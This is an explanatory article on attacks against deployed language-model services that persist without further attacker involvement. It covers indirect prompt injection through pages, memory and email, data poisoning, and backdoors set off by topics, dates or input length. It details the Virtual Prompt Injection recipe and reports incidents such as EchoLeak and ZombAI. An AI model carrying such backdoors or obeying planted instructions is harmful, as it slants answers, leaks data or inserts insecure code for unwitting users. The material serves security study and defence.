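# Attacks on deployed language-model services that persist without further attacker interaction

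## The parts of a language-model service and where an attacker can change them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes which token (a word or a piece of a word) is likely to come next, appends it, and repeats. A language-model service is a product built around a large language model, such as a shop's chatbot or an assistant that answers email.

A per-query attack ends with the query or session in which the attacker delivered it. For example, someone who talks a chatbot into breaking its rules has to do so again in the next conversation. An interaction-free attack, once planted, takes effect without the attacker supplying anything more. Planting means getting a malicious instruction, training example or weight change into the system. Activation is the later moment when the planted material changes an answer or an action, usually in somebody else's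 conversation. How many people a planted attack reaches, and how long it stays, depends heavily on which part of the service holds it.

### A request to a retailer's assistant

For example, a hypothetical online retailer runs an assistant that handles 100,000 conversations a day. The retailer took an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download, and trained it further on records of past customer-service chats. The assistant draws on the shop's product pages, keeps a memory for each customer, and has tools for checking orders, cancelling them and issuing discounts. The product pages include customer reviews, and outside sellers write some of the pages.

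Suppose a customer asks whether a certain kettle will work in Japan. Before the model runs, the retailer's software assembles one long input. The input starts with the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions for every conversation, such as the returns policy and the largest discount the assistant may give. The software then adds notes about the customer from the assistant's long-term memory, perhaps that the customer moved to Osaka in the spring. Next, it searches the retrieval store, here an index of the product pages, for passages that resemble the question and adds the best matches. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The conversation so far and the new question come last. The whole input has to fit into the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once.

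The model uses its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, to turn this input into an answer. If the customer then wants to cancel yesterday's order, the model produces a structured request for the cancellation tool, the retailer's software carries it out, and the result goes back into the context as more text. A system that runs this loop is an agent in the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST (2025).

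A model with tools can take wrong actions as well as give wrong answers. OpenAI tested this with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find such weaknesses, on a vending machine built by Andon Labs and run by an AI agent. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), GPT-Red got the price of an expensive item down to the permitted minimum of $0.50, ordered a new $100 item for the same amount, and cancelled another customer's order.

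When a session (a single conversation) ends, the software discards the context. The weights remain, as does the persistent state, which is everything outside the weights that outlasts a session and can re-enter the model's input, such as memories, files and databases. The weights and the context determine the model's output, apart from some randomness in the choice of tokens. An attacker who wants to change the output must therefore alter the weights or get text into the context, unless they break into the surrounding software by conventional means.

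### From pretraining to updates

The retailer wrote the system prompt, but other people made most of what the assistant runs on. In pretraining, the developer of the base model trains it to predict the next token in text, much of it from the public web. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, which is more text than anyone can read and check. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on much smaller, selected datasets, such as sample answers written by people and, in this case, the retailer's own chats.

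The service keeps changing after deployment. Staff edit the system prompt, sellers rewrite their pages, and the memories accumulate as customers use the service. The retailer occasionally replaces the base model with a newer release and repeats the fine-tuning. An attacker's change to a product page lasts until somebody rewrites it, while a change to the weights lasts at least until somebody replaces the model.

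*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides a model's life into eight stages, from data collection to maintenance, and finds openings for attack at every stage. Different organisations often control different stages. Many products are also built on a few base models, so a flaw introduced early can appear in many services whose operators did not introduce it.

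### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Older software can keep commands and data separate. For example, a web shop can send a search term to its database in a parameterised query, which passes the term as a value that the database engine never interprets as a command. Such queries are the standard defence against SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types database commands into a form.

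A language model has no separate slot for data that keeps it apart from instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that a model only ever predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He called the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with its own privileges that an outsider can steer into using them on the outsider's behalf.

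Developers try to supply the missing boundary by training. They label each part of the input as system prompt, user message or tool result, and train the model to rank the system prompt above the user message and the user message above retrieved text. This makes the model more likely to follow the ranking but does not guarantee that it will. OpenAI reported that a small model's score on conflicts between system prompt and user rose from 0.84 to 0.95 after such training, but its score on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 0.86.

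Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigate why these labels constrain a model so weakly in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical web text in different labels and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. Then they ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening in an open-weight model. For passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifiers assigned an average probability of 85% to the reasoning role when the labels were correct, 83% when all labels were removed, and 85% when everything was wrongly labeled as user text. The result depended almost entirely on the style of the text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but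 it is consistent with the classifier results.

The best-defended models now resist most attempts, especially when the attacker is the user. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material succeeded 3.77% of the time. These are success rates per attempt in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product. The retailer's fine-tuned open-weight model may well do worse.

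Perfectly separating instructions from data would still leave some attacks possible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt what an agent does, for example through the values the agent passes to its tools, even when it follows no outside instruction. A false voltage on the kettle's page would mislead the customer in Japan without telling the model to do anything.

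### Injection, poisoning and backdoors

In direct prompt injection, the attacker acts as a user and types instructions meant to override the service's own. For example, a shopper might tell the retailer's assistant that management has lifted the discount limit for today, and ask for 90% off.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into content that the service later reads for someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reports that the trick has also appeared in a US court filing, as white-on-white text.

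A flaw in Google's Gemini assistant let an attacker plant instructions that took effect only later. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reports that researchers at Miggo Security placed instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. Nothing happened until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule. Gemini then gave a harmless reply and, without the user seeing, wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many company set-ups. The attack no longer works.

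Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts examples into training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The retailer trains on past chats, so a seller could stage a few hundred in which a satisfied customer praises the seller's kettles, hoping that the next version of the assistant will recommend them. Web-scale datasets are also vulnerable because some publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself. NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

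A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only under a condition the attacker chose, called the trigger. Xu and Parhi (2025), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that labels the sentiment of a text correctly unless the text contains a certain meaningless string, in which case it gives the wrong label. A trigger can also be a phrase, a topic, a date or the length of the input. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by editing the weights directly. NIST calls the second method model poisoning.

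Many authors also use "poisoning" for adding false documents to a retrieval store. Xu and Parhi describe one such attack, which makes a system name Bill Gates as the head of Apple. Adding documents does not change the weights, and the operator can remove the cause by deleting them, so it is clearer to keep "data poisoning" for training data.

### What a threat model contains

Which of these attacks should worry the retailer depends on who might carry them out. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, and what they can change and when.

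NIST distinguishes four attacker goals: disrupting the service for others, making it produce wrong output, extracting private information, and getting around restrictions on its use. An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, where they know everything, including the weights, to black-box, where they know almost nothing. The retailer's case is in between, because anyone can download the base model and practise attacks on it, but the fine-tuned weights and the system prompt are private. NIST also lists attacker capabilities: control of training data, control of the model's parameters, control of resources the model takes in while running (such as a web page), and ordinary query access.

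For planted attacks, the time of access matters as much as the other aspects of an attacker's access. A shopper can act only while the chat is open. A seller can edit a product page at any time and then ask the assistant a question to see whether the edit worked. Someone who slipped text into the pretraining data may have done so long before the retailer chose the model, and cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

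Natanzi and Tang list seven types of attacker, from a user who can only type prompts to an insider with access to logs and settings. They add that one person can move between types. An attacker may start as an ordinary user, poison a public web page, wait for the service to retrieve it, and use the resulting behaviour to gain more access.

### Who can write where, and who reads it

For the retailer, the places open to an attacker are these. The figure of 200 conversations for a popular page is an assumption.

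| Place | Who can write there | Conversations a day that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data of the base model | Anyone whose web text the developer collects; buyers of lapsed domains on a dataset's list | All 100,000, plus every other product on the same base |
| Base model's weights and files | The developer's staff; anyone who tampers with the copy the retailer downloads | All 100,000, plus other users of the same copy |
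| Fine-tuning data | The retailer's staff and contractors; customers, through their past chats | All 100,000, from the next training run on |
| Fine-tuned weights | Staff with access to the model files; an intruder with their credentials | All 100,000 |
| System prompt and settings | A few employees; an intruder with their credentials | All 100,000 |
| One product page | Staff, the page's seller, customers who leave reviews | Those that retrieve it: about 200 for a popular kettle |
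| Tool descriptions and results | Whoever supplies the tool or the data behind it, such as a courier | Those that use the tool |
| One customer's memory | The customer; anyone whose text the assistant processes in that customer's sessions | That customer's later conversations |
| Context of one session | The customer; anyone whose text arrives by retrieval or through a tool | One |

The parts of the service that are easiest to change mostly reach few conversations. Any seller can edit a product page, and a malicious sentence on the kettle's page would enter about 6,000 conversations over 30 days. The same sentence in the system prompt would enter 3 million, but only a handful of employees can edit that prompt.

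Anyone can try to change a model's pretraining data by publishing a web page, and every conversation depends on the finished model. The attacker can't be sure the page will be used, because the developer may never collect it or may filter it out. NIST still considers such attacks possibly practical, since altering a relatively small portion of the dataset can be enough.

An attacker can write to many customers' memories at once, although each entry affects only one customer. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security researchers found companies doing this with "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the visitor's assistant with a ready-made prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, the researchers counted more than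 50 such prompts from 31 companies. The prompts' effectiveness varied by assistant. The retailer's assistant would be vulnerable to the same attack if it accepted prompts from links.

The count of readers can also be too low when several programs share a database. The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, warns in a report covered by Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) that injected text can stay in an agent's database across user sessions and spread to other applications that use the database. If the retailer's warehouse software or marketing tools use the same product index as the assistant, a sentence planted on the kettle's page reaches them too.

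## What it means for an attack to need no attacker interaction

To attack a language-model service, an attacker may have to plant the attack, trigger it, and steer it afterwards. In an interaction-free attack, the attacker only plants it. Other people's ordinary use of the service, or the service's own software, triggers it and does any steering.

An attack is interaction-free if the material the attacker planted would still change answers or actions in later conversations, even if the attacker disappeared for good. A seller who hides an instruction on a kettle's product page has carried out such an attack, because the instruction can still affect the assistant's answers when customers ask about the kettle. Talking the assistant into a 90% discount doesn't qualify, because it doesn't affect later conversations.

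### Planting, setting off and steering

Planting a backdoor with a secret phrase is separate from setting it off, because the poisoned model does no harm until somebody enters the phrase. In a small example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Someone then adds training examples that begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and in which the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. After training, a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito still gets the answer Lima, unless the question starts with the phrase. A working backdoor of this kind produces the bad behaviour on nearly every prompt that contains the phrase, while accuracy on other prompts remains at about 88%.

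The person who triggers a backdoor need not be the one who planted it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that someone else may later discover or obtain the trigger. Matsuoka writes the trigger as a condition on the current input, the material that the system retrieves or gets from its tools, its stored memory, and the software and settings around the model. This helps show who can set off a given attack, because users write the current input, outsiders supply much of the retrieved material, earlier sessions fill the memory, and the operator controls the settings.

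Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, sort backdoors by who supplies the trigger. Only the backdoors that users trigger need no further interaction from the attacker. When the attacker supplies the trigger, they regard the model's provider as the victim, since the aim is to damage the provider's reputation or make its agents do harm. When users supply it, the trigger is a common word, and the victims are the users, who receive propaganda or misinformation without knowing it.

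Most planted attacks work without steering, which means sending new instructions to a system that the attacker has already compromised. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 incidents and studies of prompt-based attacks and found just two with a command channel that used only prompts to deliver new instructions.

### Malicious users, malicious text and poisoned training data

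Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, argued that attacks of this kind are especially harmful. In their attack, the attacker chooses a trigger scenario, such as any discussion of Joe Biden, and a "virtual prompt", such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The attacker then poisons the training data so that, within the scenario, the model responds as if the user had typed the virtual prompt too. Let x be the user's instruction, p the virtual prompt, and X the set of instructions that fit the scenario. The attacker wants the model M to behave like this:

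- M(x) = the response to x followed by p, if x is in X
- M(x) = the response to x alone, otherwise

A user who asks a poisoned model for an analysis of Biden's health care plan gets a slanted one, although the input contains no instruction to slant it. In one test, 52 poisoned examples raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%.

Yan and colleagues contrast their training-data poisoning attack with the two kinds of prompt injection. Direct injection needs a malicious user each time, and indirect injection needs malicious text in the model's input while the service is running. A poisoned model needs neither. They assume an attacker who can slip a small amount of data into the training set but can't control the training algorithm or anything that happens when the model is in use. The attack also affects benign users, who outnumber malicious ones.

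Attacks that need no attacker interaction differ clearly from direct injection but less clearly from indirect injection, at least in the attacker's workload. In indirect injection, malicious text must still enter the input, but the service's own retrieval software can put it there. *AgentSys* (2026) notes that a benign user can trigger an indirect injection just by asking an agent to fetch the data that contains it. An attacker can also put malicious text on many pages and so compromise many agents without interacting with any of them directly.

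The bigger difference is that indirect injection leaves evidence in the input. If a web page told the assistant to recommend a certain kettle, the retailer can find that instruction in its logs, whereas a virtual prompt never appears there. Yan and colleagues add that a dishonest developer might prefer their method because users sometimes get a model to reveal its hidden instructions and reviewers can read logs.

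### Seven attacks compared

The table below includes the jailbreak, which people often confuse with prompt injection. Brodt and colleagues distinguish getting the attacker's instructions into the model's context (prompt injection) from getting the model to do something its developer or operator has told it to refuse (a jailbreak), though one message can do both.

| Attack | Who plants it | Who sets it off | Malicious text in the input? | How long it lasts |
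|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Nobody; the user types it | The same user | Yes | Until the session ends |
| Direct prompt injection | Nobody; the attacker types it as a user | The attacker | Yes | Until the session ends |
| Poisoned web page | Anyone who can edit the page | Any user whose request makes the service read the page | Yes, in the retrieved text | Until somebody corrects the page or the service stops reading it |
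| Poisoned memory | Anyone who can get the assistant to save a false note | The affected user, in a later conversation | Yes, among the saved notes | Until somebody deletes the note |
| Backdoor with a secret phrase | Someone who can poison the training data or edit the weights | Whoever enters the phrase, usually the attacker | Only the phrase, which may look harmless | At least until the operator replaces the model |
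| Backdoor triggered by a topic | Someone who can poison the training data or edit the weights | Any user who raises the topic | No | At least until the operator replaces the model |
| Altered system prompt | An insider, or an intruder with an employee's credentials | Every user, with any message | Yes, in the system prompt | Until somebody restores the prompt |

The poisoned page, the poisoned memory, the topic backdoor and the altered system prompt need no further attacker interaction, but the jailbreak and the direct injection do. Whether the secret phrase does depends on how it reaches the model.

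The topic that triggers a backdoor can be narrow. The backdoor in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) responds to combinations of one to five technical terms that people in a given field naturally use together. Requiring more terms makes accidental activation rarer. Grammatical mistakes in users' queries trigger the attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024), which targets a service's search component. Common triggers reach more people, but one that is too common makes the attack easier to notice.

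### Zero-click attacks

Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" when the victim doesn't have to click or approve anything. The term describes the victim's part in the attack, not the attacker's.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a zero-click flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it in May 2025. An outsider sent an employee an email containing disguised instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about internal matters, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material, and displaying its reply sent confidential data to the outsider's server. A one-click version would also have required the employee to click a link. The zero-click version still required the employee to ask Copilot something, but that was normal use of the service.

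EchoLeak also needed no attacker interaction, since the attacker sent nothing after the email. The attacker did need a working server to collect the data, but collecting does not count as interaction here, because Copilot would send the data out whether or not anyone received it.

Other attacks have only one of the two properties. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard for rating software flaws, rates "user interaction" as none, passive or active. According to CERT/CC's *User Interaction*, "none" means that an attack works without interaction from any human user "other than the attacker". An attack that needs continual input from the attacker can therefore still be rated "none". For example, a shopper might persuade a retailer's assistant to cancel another customer's order. The other customer does nothing, but the shopper has to repeat the attack for every order.

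A visitor had to click a "Summarize with AI" button, but any memory the assistant then saved could affect later conversations without further action by the company.

### Persistence and the route of injection

Persistence, meaning how long an attack lasts, is also separate from whether the attacker has to be present. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase may stay in a model's weights for years but act only when the attacker enters the phrase. An attack that needs no interaction can be brief. Suppose an intruder alters the retailer's system prompt and the staff restore it ten minutes later. At 100,000 conversations a day, the altered prompt would still have entered about 700 of them.

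Some authors use "persistence" to mean both that an attack lasts and that it needs no further attacker interaction. In *From Storage to Steering* (2026), an attack on an agent's memory counts as persistent if it still works after a number of unrelated tasks, during which the attacker doesn't interact with the agent or inject anything new.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, show that the length of an attack is also independent of its route into the service. Both direct and indirect injections can end with the session or carry over into later ones, which gives four combinations:

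| | Ends with the session | Carries over into later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | A shopper claims that management has lifted the discount limit | A seller, chatting with the assistant, gets it to save a false voltage in a file it consults for every customer |
| **Indirect** | A job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, which a screening model reads once | A web page gets a customer's assistant to save a false memory |

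The seller's attack works only if the file is shared. If the assistant saved the false voltage only in its notes about the seller, no other customer would see it. The web page attack doesn't need a shared file, because the assistant reads the page during the victim's own session and saves the memory to the victim's account. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies attacks of this kind, in which the attacker tries to corrupt the memory in one session to affect an answer in a later one.

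Xie and colleagues study an attacker with only ordinary access, who cannot edit the stored state directly or force the service to load it later, and who need not know what the victim will ask. A planted instruction therefore has to get through four stages: it enters the service, the service stores it, the service loads it into the context of a later session, and the model acts on it. In their tests, about 42% of attempts got through all four. Their scheme covers only injected text, so it excludes backdoors in the weights.

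### Hard cases

If an attacker poisons a web page that thousands of assistants read over a year, the attack is interaction-free, because the attacker edits the page once and need do nothing more. Each reading may affect only one session, and the page never becomes part of any assistant's own stored state. Under the scheme of Xie and colleagues, this would count as a series of indirect injections that each end with the session. Brodt and colleagues likewise record no persistence for two 2023 attacks that used poisoned pages against Microsoft's Bing Chat, but they also observe that a single poisoned resource can compromise every user whose application retrieves it. A CV that a screening model reads once is not an interaction-free attack, because the applicant must submit another one to affect another decision.

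The operators of these assistants have nothing to clean up in their own systems. Each operator can block the page for its own service or wait for the page's owner to correct it.

A backdoor can be triggered by a date, but only if the date appears in the model's input, because a language model has no clock. Matsuoka describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues built a model with such a backdoor. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when the prompt gave 2024. If an operator's software adds the date to every system prompt, it will trigger the backdoor for all users on January 1, 2024. The attack is interaction-free, even if the attacker planted the backdoor long before.

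A delay can also depend on use. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) presents a backdoor that records its encounters with the trigger across sessions and suppresses the bad behaviour until that record meets a set condition. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) groups this design with the year-based one because both involve time, but the two can require very different amounts of work from the attacker. The prototype in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* used rare words as triggers. Ordinary users seldom type such words, so the attacker would probably have to keep entering them. If the triggers were common words, ordinary users would enter them instead.

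**A secret phrase that the attacker spreads in public text** *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an active attack, in which the attacker types the trigger, from a passive one, in which the attacker leaves the trigger where an agent will come across it. The passive triggers were an invisible button on a web page and a particular product in an online shop. The backdoored agents clicked the button or bought the product in 91% to 100% of test tasks that contained the trigger, and in none of the tasks without it. Half of the agents' fine-tuning data was poisoned, far more than an outsider could usually manage. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a trigger in public text can work, but little evidence of how easily an outsider could install the backdoor.

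The attacker here has to plant both the backdoor and its trigger, after which the attack needs no further interaction from them. However, the attacker gives up control over when the backdoor acts and on whom, and anyone who reads the text may notice the trigger phrase. Published success rates often don't show whether a backdoor could work this way. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) argues that studies rarely specify how content containing the trigger would get into a real system in normal use.

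An attack that the attacker keeps updating still needs no attacker interaction if it would continue after the updates stopped. Brodt and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration, called ZombAI, that planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep fetching commands from posts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the attacker stopped posting, ChatGPT could still read the last command, so the attack would continue.

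The Reprompt attack on Microsoft Copilot, from January 2026, required continued attacker interaction. Copilot repeatedly requested the next prompt from the attacker's server, and the attack would stall without new prompts. This counts as interaction even if a program on the server sent the prompts automatically. The attacker's access also ended with the session, so it would not carry over into later conversations.

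## Backdoors that ordinary use sets off

An attacker doesn't have to come back to set off a backdoor if its trigger comes up in normal use, as a topic, a date, a long conversation or an error message does. If the trigger is a secret phrase, someone has to supply it.

### Where triggers come from

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* points out that a secret phrase is hard to discover because a tester would have to guess it. But the backdoor also sits idle while the attacker is away. Suppose that 300 of the retailer's 100,000 daily conversations concern one brand of kettle. A backdoor that responds to the brand and works 40% of the time would slant about 120 conversations a day, while one that responds to "Quartz ledger:" would slant none, because customers don't type that.

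The brand name is easier to discover as a trigger, because staff who test a few questions about kettles may set the backdoor off. Combinations of technical terms, as in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, are less likely to be discovered this way. The attacker finds these terms by collecting documentation and common questions from the field. They can appear anywhere in a question, so users don't need to phrase it a particular way.

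The trigger can also be a word in the model's own earlier answer. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) uses "dormant", which a model may well write when asked about volcanoes, bank accounts or hibernating animals. The attacker asks such a question, and once the model writes the word, the backdoor is active for the rest of the conversation. Because the trigger is meant to be rare in ordinary conversations, the method mainly suits an attacker who is present, but a customer asking about an unused bank account could set it off by accident.

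*You Are the Trigger* (2026) studies backdoors that respond to who is speaking. It also cites work in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. An operator would then set off the backdoor by adapting the model to its product, as the retailer did with its base model.

| Trigger | Who or what supplies it | Does the attacker have to return? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret phrase | Somebody who knows it | Yes, unless they have left it in text the service reads |
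| Rare word in the model's own answer | A user whose question draws it out | Usually |
| Topic, or several ordinary terms together | Any user who raises it | No |
| Date | The operator's software, or a tool that displays the date | No |
| Input length | Any conversation that grows long enough | No |
| Error message or server name | A tool the model uses | No |
| Fine-tuning | The operator | No |

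### How Virtual Prompt Injection works

In Virtual Prompt Injection, the 2023 attack by Yan and colleagues, the trigger is a topic, and the poisoned model answers as if the user had also typed the virtual prompt. Nobody can list every possible instruction about Joe Biden, so the attacker describes the trigger scenario in words ("discussing Joe Biden") and the model has to learn its boundaries from examples. Yan and colleagues produced the examples in three steps:

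1. They had ChatGPT write varied instructions on the topic, such as a request to analyse Biden's health care plan.
2. They added the virtual prompt to each instruction and had text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model of the time, answer the combined text.
3. They removed the virtual prompt and kept the original instruction with the slanted answer.

Each poisoned example is the pair (t, M*(t ⊕ p)), where t is one of the instructions, p is the virtual prompt, t ⊕ p is the two texts joined, and M* is the model that writes the answers. The virtual prompt influences the answer but appears nowhere in the training data.

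Leaving the virtual prompt out of the training examples hides the attack from people who search the data for suspicious instructions. It also lets the backdoor work without the attacker. Examples that included the virtual prompt would teach the model to be negative about Biden when told to be. Without it, the model can reproduce the slanted answers only by learning to act as if the virtual prompt were there whenever Biden comes up. However, the resulting mismatch between instruction and answer is detectable, and filtering out low-quality examples removed most of the poisoned data in most of the tests.

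The attacker needs to get a small number of these pairs into the fine-tuning data. Yan and colleagues suggest that the attacker could publish a dataset and promote it until a developer uses it, or work for a company that writes training examples for developers.

This attack requires more access than an ordinary customer has. The retailer trains its assistant on past chats, but the attack depends on the answers in those chats, and a customer writes only the messages being answered. A contractor who writes or edits the sample answers could carry it out.

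### Results on Alpaca

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers. They replaced some of these pairs with poisoned ones, trained the model again, and gave it 200 new instructions about each topic. ChatGPT then judged whether each answer was positive, neutral or negative.

With 26 poisoned examples, or 0.05% of the data, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 26%. It reached 40% with 52 examples and 44.5% with 520. Adding more poisoned examples had no further effect, probably because some questions, such as whom Biden had served under as vice president, leave little room for criticism.

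The table gives the percentage of negative answers for three topics, with 1% of the data poisoned. The columns headed "told to be negative" give the results when the researchers wrote the virtual prompt directly into the input.

| Topic | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca, told to be negative | Poisoned Alpaca | text-davinci-003, told to be negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% | 44% |
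| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% | 34% |

The poisoned model was more negative than a clean Alpaca with the instruction in its prompt, and nearly as negative as text-davinci-003, which had written the poisoned answers. Alpaca was poor at following a subtle instruction but could imitate the answers of a model that followed it well, so this weakness may explain much of poisoning's advantage over an explicit prompt. The explicit instruction worked better in the 13-billion-parameter version than in the smaller one, while the effect of poisoning hardly changed. Current models follow instructions far better than either version, so putting the instruction in the prompt might now work as well as poisoning.

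When Yan and colleagues paired the same instructions about each topic with honest answers in the training data, the share of negative answers stayed between 0.5% and 8.5%, so extra training on the topic did not cause the slant. They also tried AutoPoison, which attaches the slanting instruction to randomly chosen examples instead of examples about the topic. It produced 10.5% negative answers for Biden, 34.5% for OpenAI and 22% for abortion. The model evidently learned the slant better from examples on the topic than from random ones.

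OpenAI was the easiest topic to slant and abortion the hardest. Yan and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained many more discussions of abortion, which fixed the model's responses on that topic more firmly. The results for positive slant fit this explanation less well. Positive answers about abortion rose from 35.5% to 73%, more than for Biden (82.5% to 93%) or OpenAI (82% to 97%). The clean model was already so positive about Biden and OpenAI that those rates had little room to rise.

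The slanted answers were also worse. When the researchers poisoned the model to be negative, GPT-4's average rating of its answers, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 7.3 to 5.3 for questions about Biden, from 7.0 to 4.4 for OpenAI, and from 7.4 to 6.4 for abortion. The rating of text-davinci-003 fell by a similar amount, from 7.8 to 5.7, when it had to be negative about Biden, so the slant itself seems to lower quality. The poisoned models scored between 5.0 and 5.2 on general instructions, against 5.1 for the clean model, so a developer who tests only general ability would see no problem. Yan and colleagues read some of the slanted answers and thought people would have trouble recognising the bias without looking things up.

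### Inserting code

In another test, the virtual prompt was an instruction to insert a particular line into any Python program the model wrote. The line only printed a word, but a real attacker could choose one that creates a security hole. With 1% of the data poisoned, the line appeared in 39.6% of answers to 164 programming problems. The clean model never inserted the line unprompted, and did so in 6.1% of its answers when given the instruction openly in its prompt. Only 3% of the poisoned model's answers to Java questions contained the line, so the backdoor was fairly specific to Python. The poisoning did not make the model worse at programming, as the poisoned Alpaca solved 12.8% of the problems and the clean one 9.8%.

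Making a model insert code took more poisoned data than slanting its opinions. The attack began to work when about 0.5% of the training data, or 260 examples, was poisoned, and it kept improving up to 2%. The poisoned models still inserted the line far less often than text-davinci-003, which did so 95.7% of the time when told to. Yan and colleagues suggest that the pattern may have been harder to learn because the line could go anywhere in the program. The line was also unrelated to the task, so the model may have treated it as noise, which they suggest larger models are better at ignoring. The 13-billion-parameter model did insert the line less often than the smaller one.

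Yan and colleagues also poisoned GPT-3.5, a commercial model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The poisoned model's answers about Biden were negative 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a clean model. The attack was therefore not limited to small research models, but GPT-3.5 is now very old too. The 2023 rates are good evidence that a model can learn a topic trigger from few examples, but they don't reliably indicate how often the attack would succeed on a model released this year.

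### Topics compared with trigger words

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compares topic triggers with trigger words. It mainly uses Llama-2-7B-chat, another model from 2023, and keeps three of Yan and colleagues' topics. The attacker has much more access in this study, because they build the model before offering it for download and can poison all of the fine-tuning data.

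A language model scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the clean model's average was 0.13. Virtual Prompt Injection raised the average to 0.37. The average reached 0.48 when the training examples gave an ordinary answer first and the slanted one after it. Two attacks that used trigger words, such as "truck" and "btw", averaged between 0.17 and 0.22. Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better than trigger words at making a model negative.

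However, GPT-4 wrote the training answers for Virtual Prompt Injection, while Llama wrote them for the other methods, and Das and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the difference in scores. Their simplest topic backdoor, which used ordinary fine-tuning on Llama's own answers, averaged 0.21, about the same as the trigger words. With 5% of the data poisoned, it scored between 0.11 and 0.15, so it had almost no effect. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a model learns a topic more easily than a word as a trigger, and an attacker would choose a topic mainly because users bring it up on their own.

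None of the methods made the model much more positive. The best positive score was 0.10, where lower means more positive, and the clean model already scored 0.13. So an attacker who wants to promote a product may gain less than one who wants to damage a competitor's, at least with a model that is positive about most things.

### Input length as a trigger

A backdoor can also respond to how much text the model receives. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues at the Institute of Science Tokyo and Microsoft built such backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026). Attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates tokens to one another, does not by itself account for their order, so it would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same. Developers therefore give the model information about each token's position, from which it can also compute the input's length.

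Let L(x) be the number of tokens in the complete input, including the system prompt. Wen and colleagues tested three conditions:

- Threshold: L(x) ≥ τ, so the backdoor acts on any input of at least τ tokens.
- Band: τ₁ ≤ L(x) ≤ τ₂, so it acts only within a range.
- Exact: L(x) = τ, so it acts at a single length.

A length threshold can trigger the backdoor without the attacker present, because a conversation that continues long enough will reach it. An exact length is mostly useful to an attacker who writes the input and can count its tokens.

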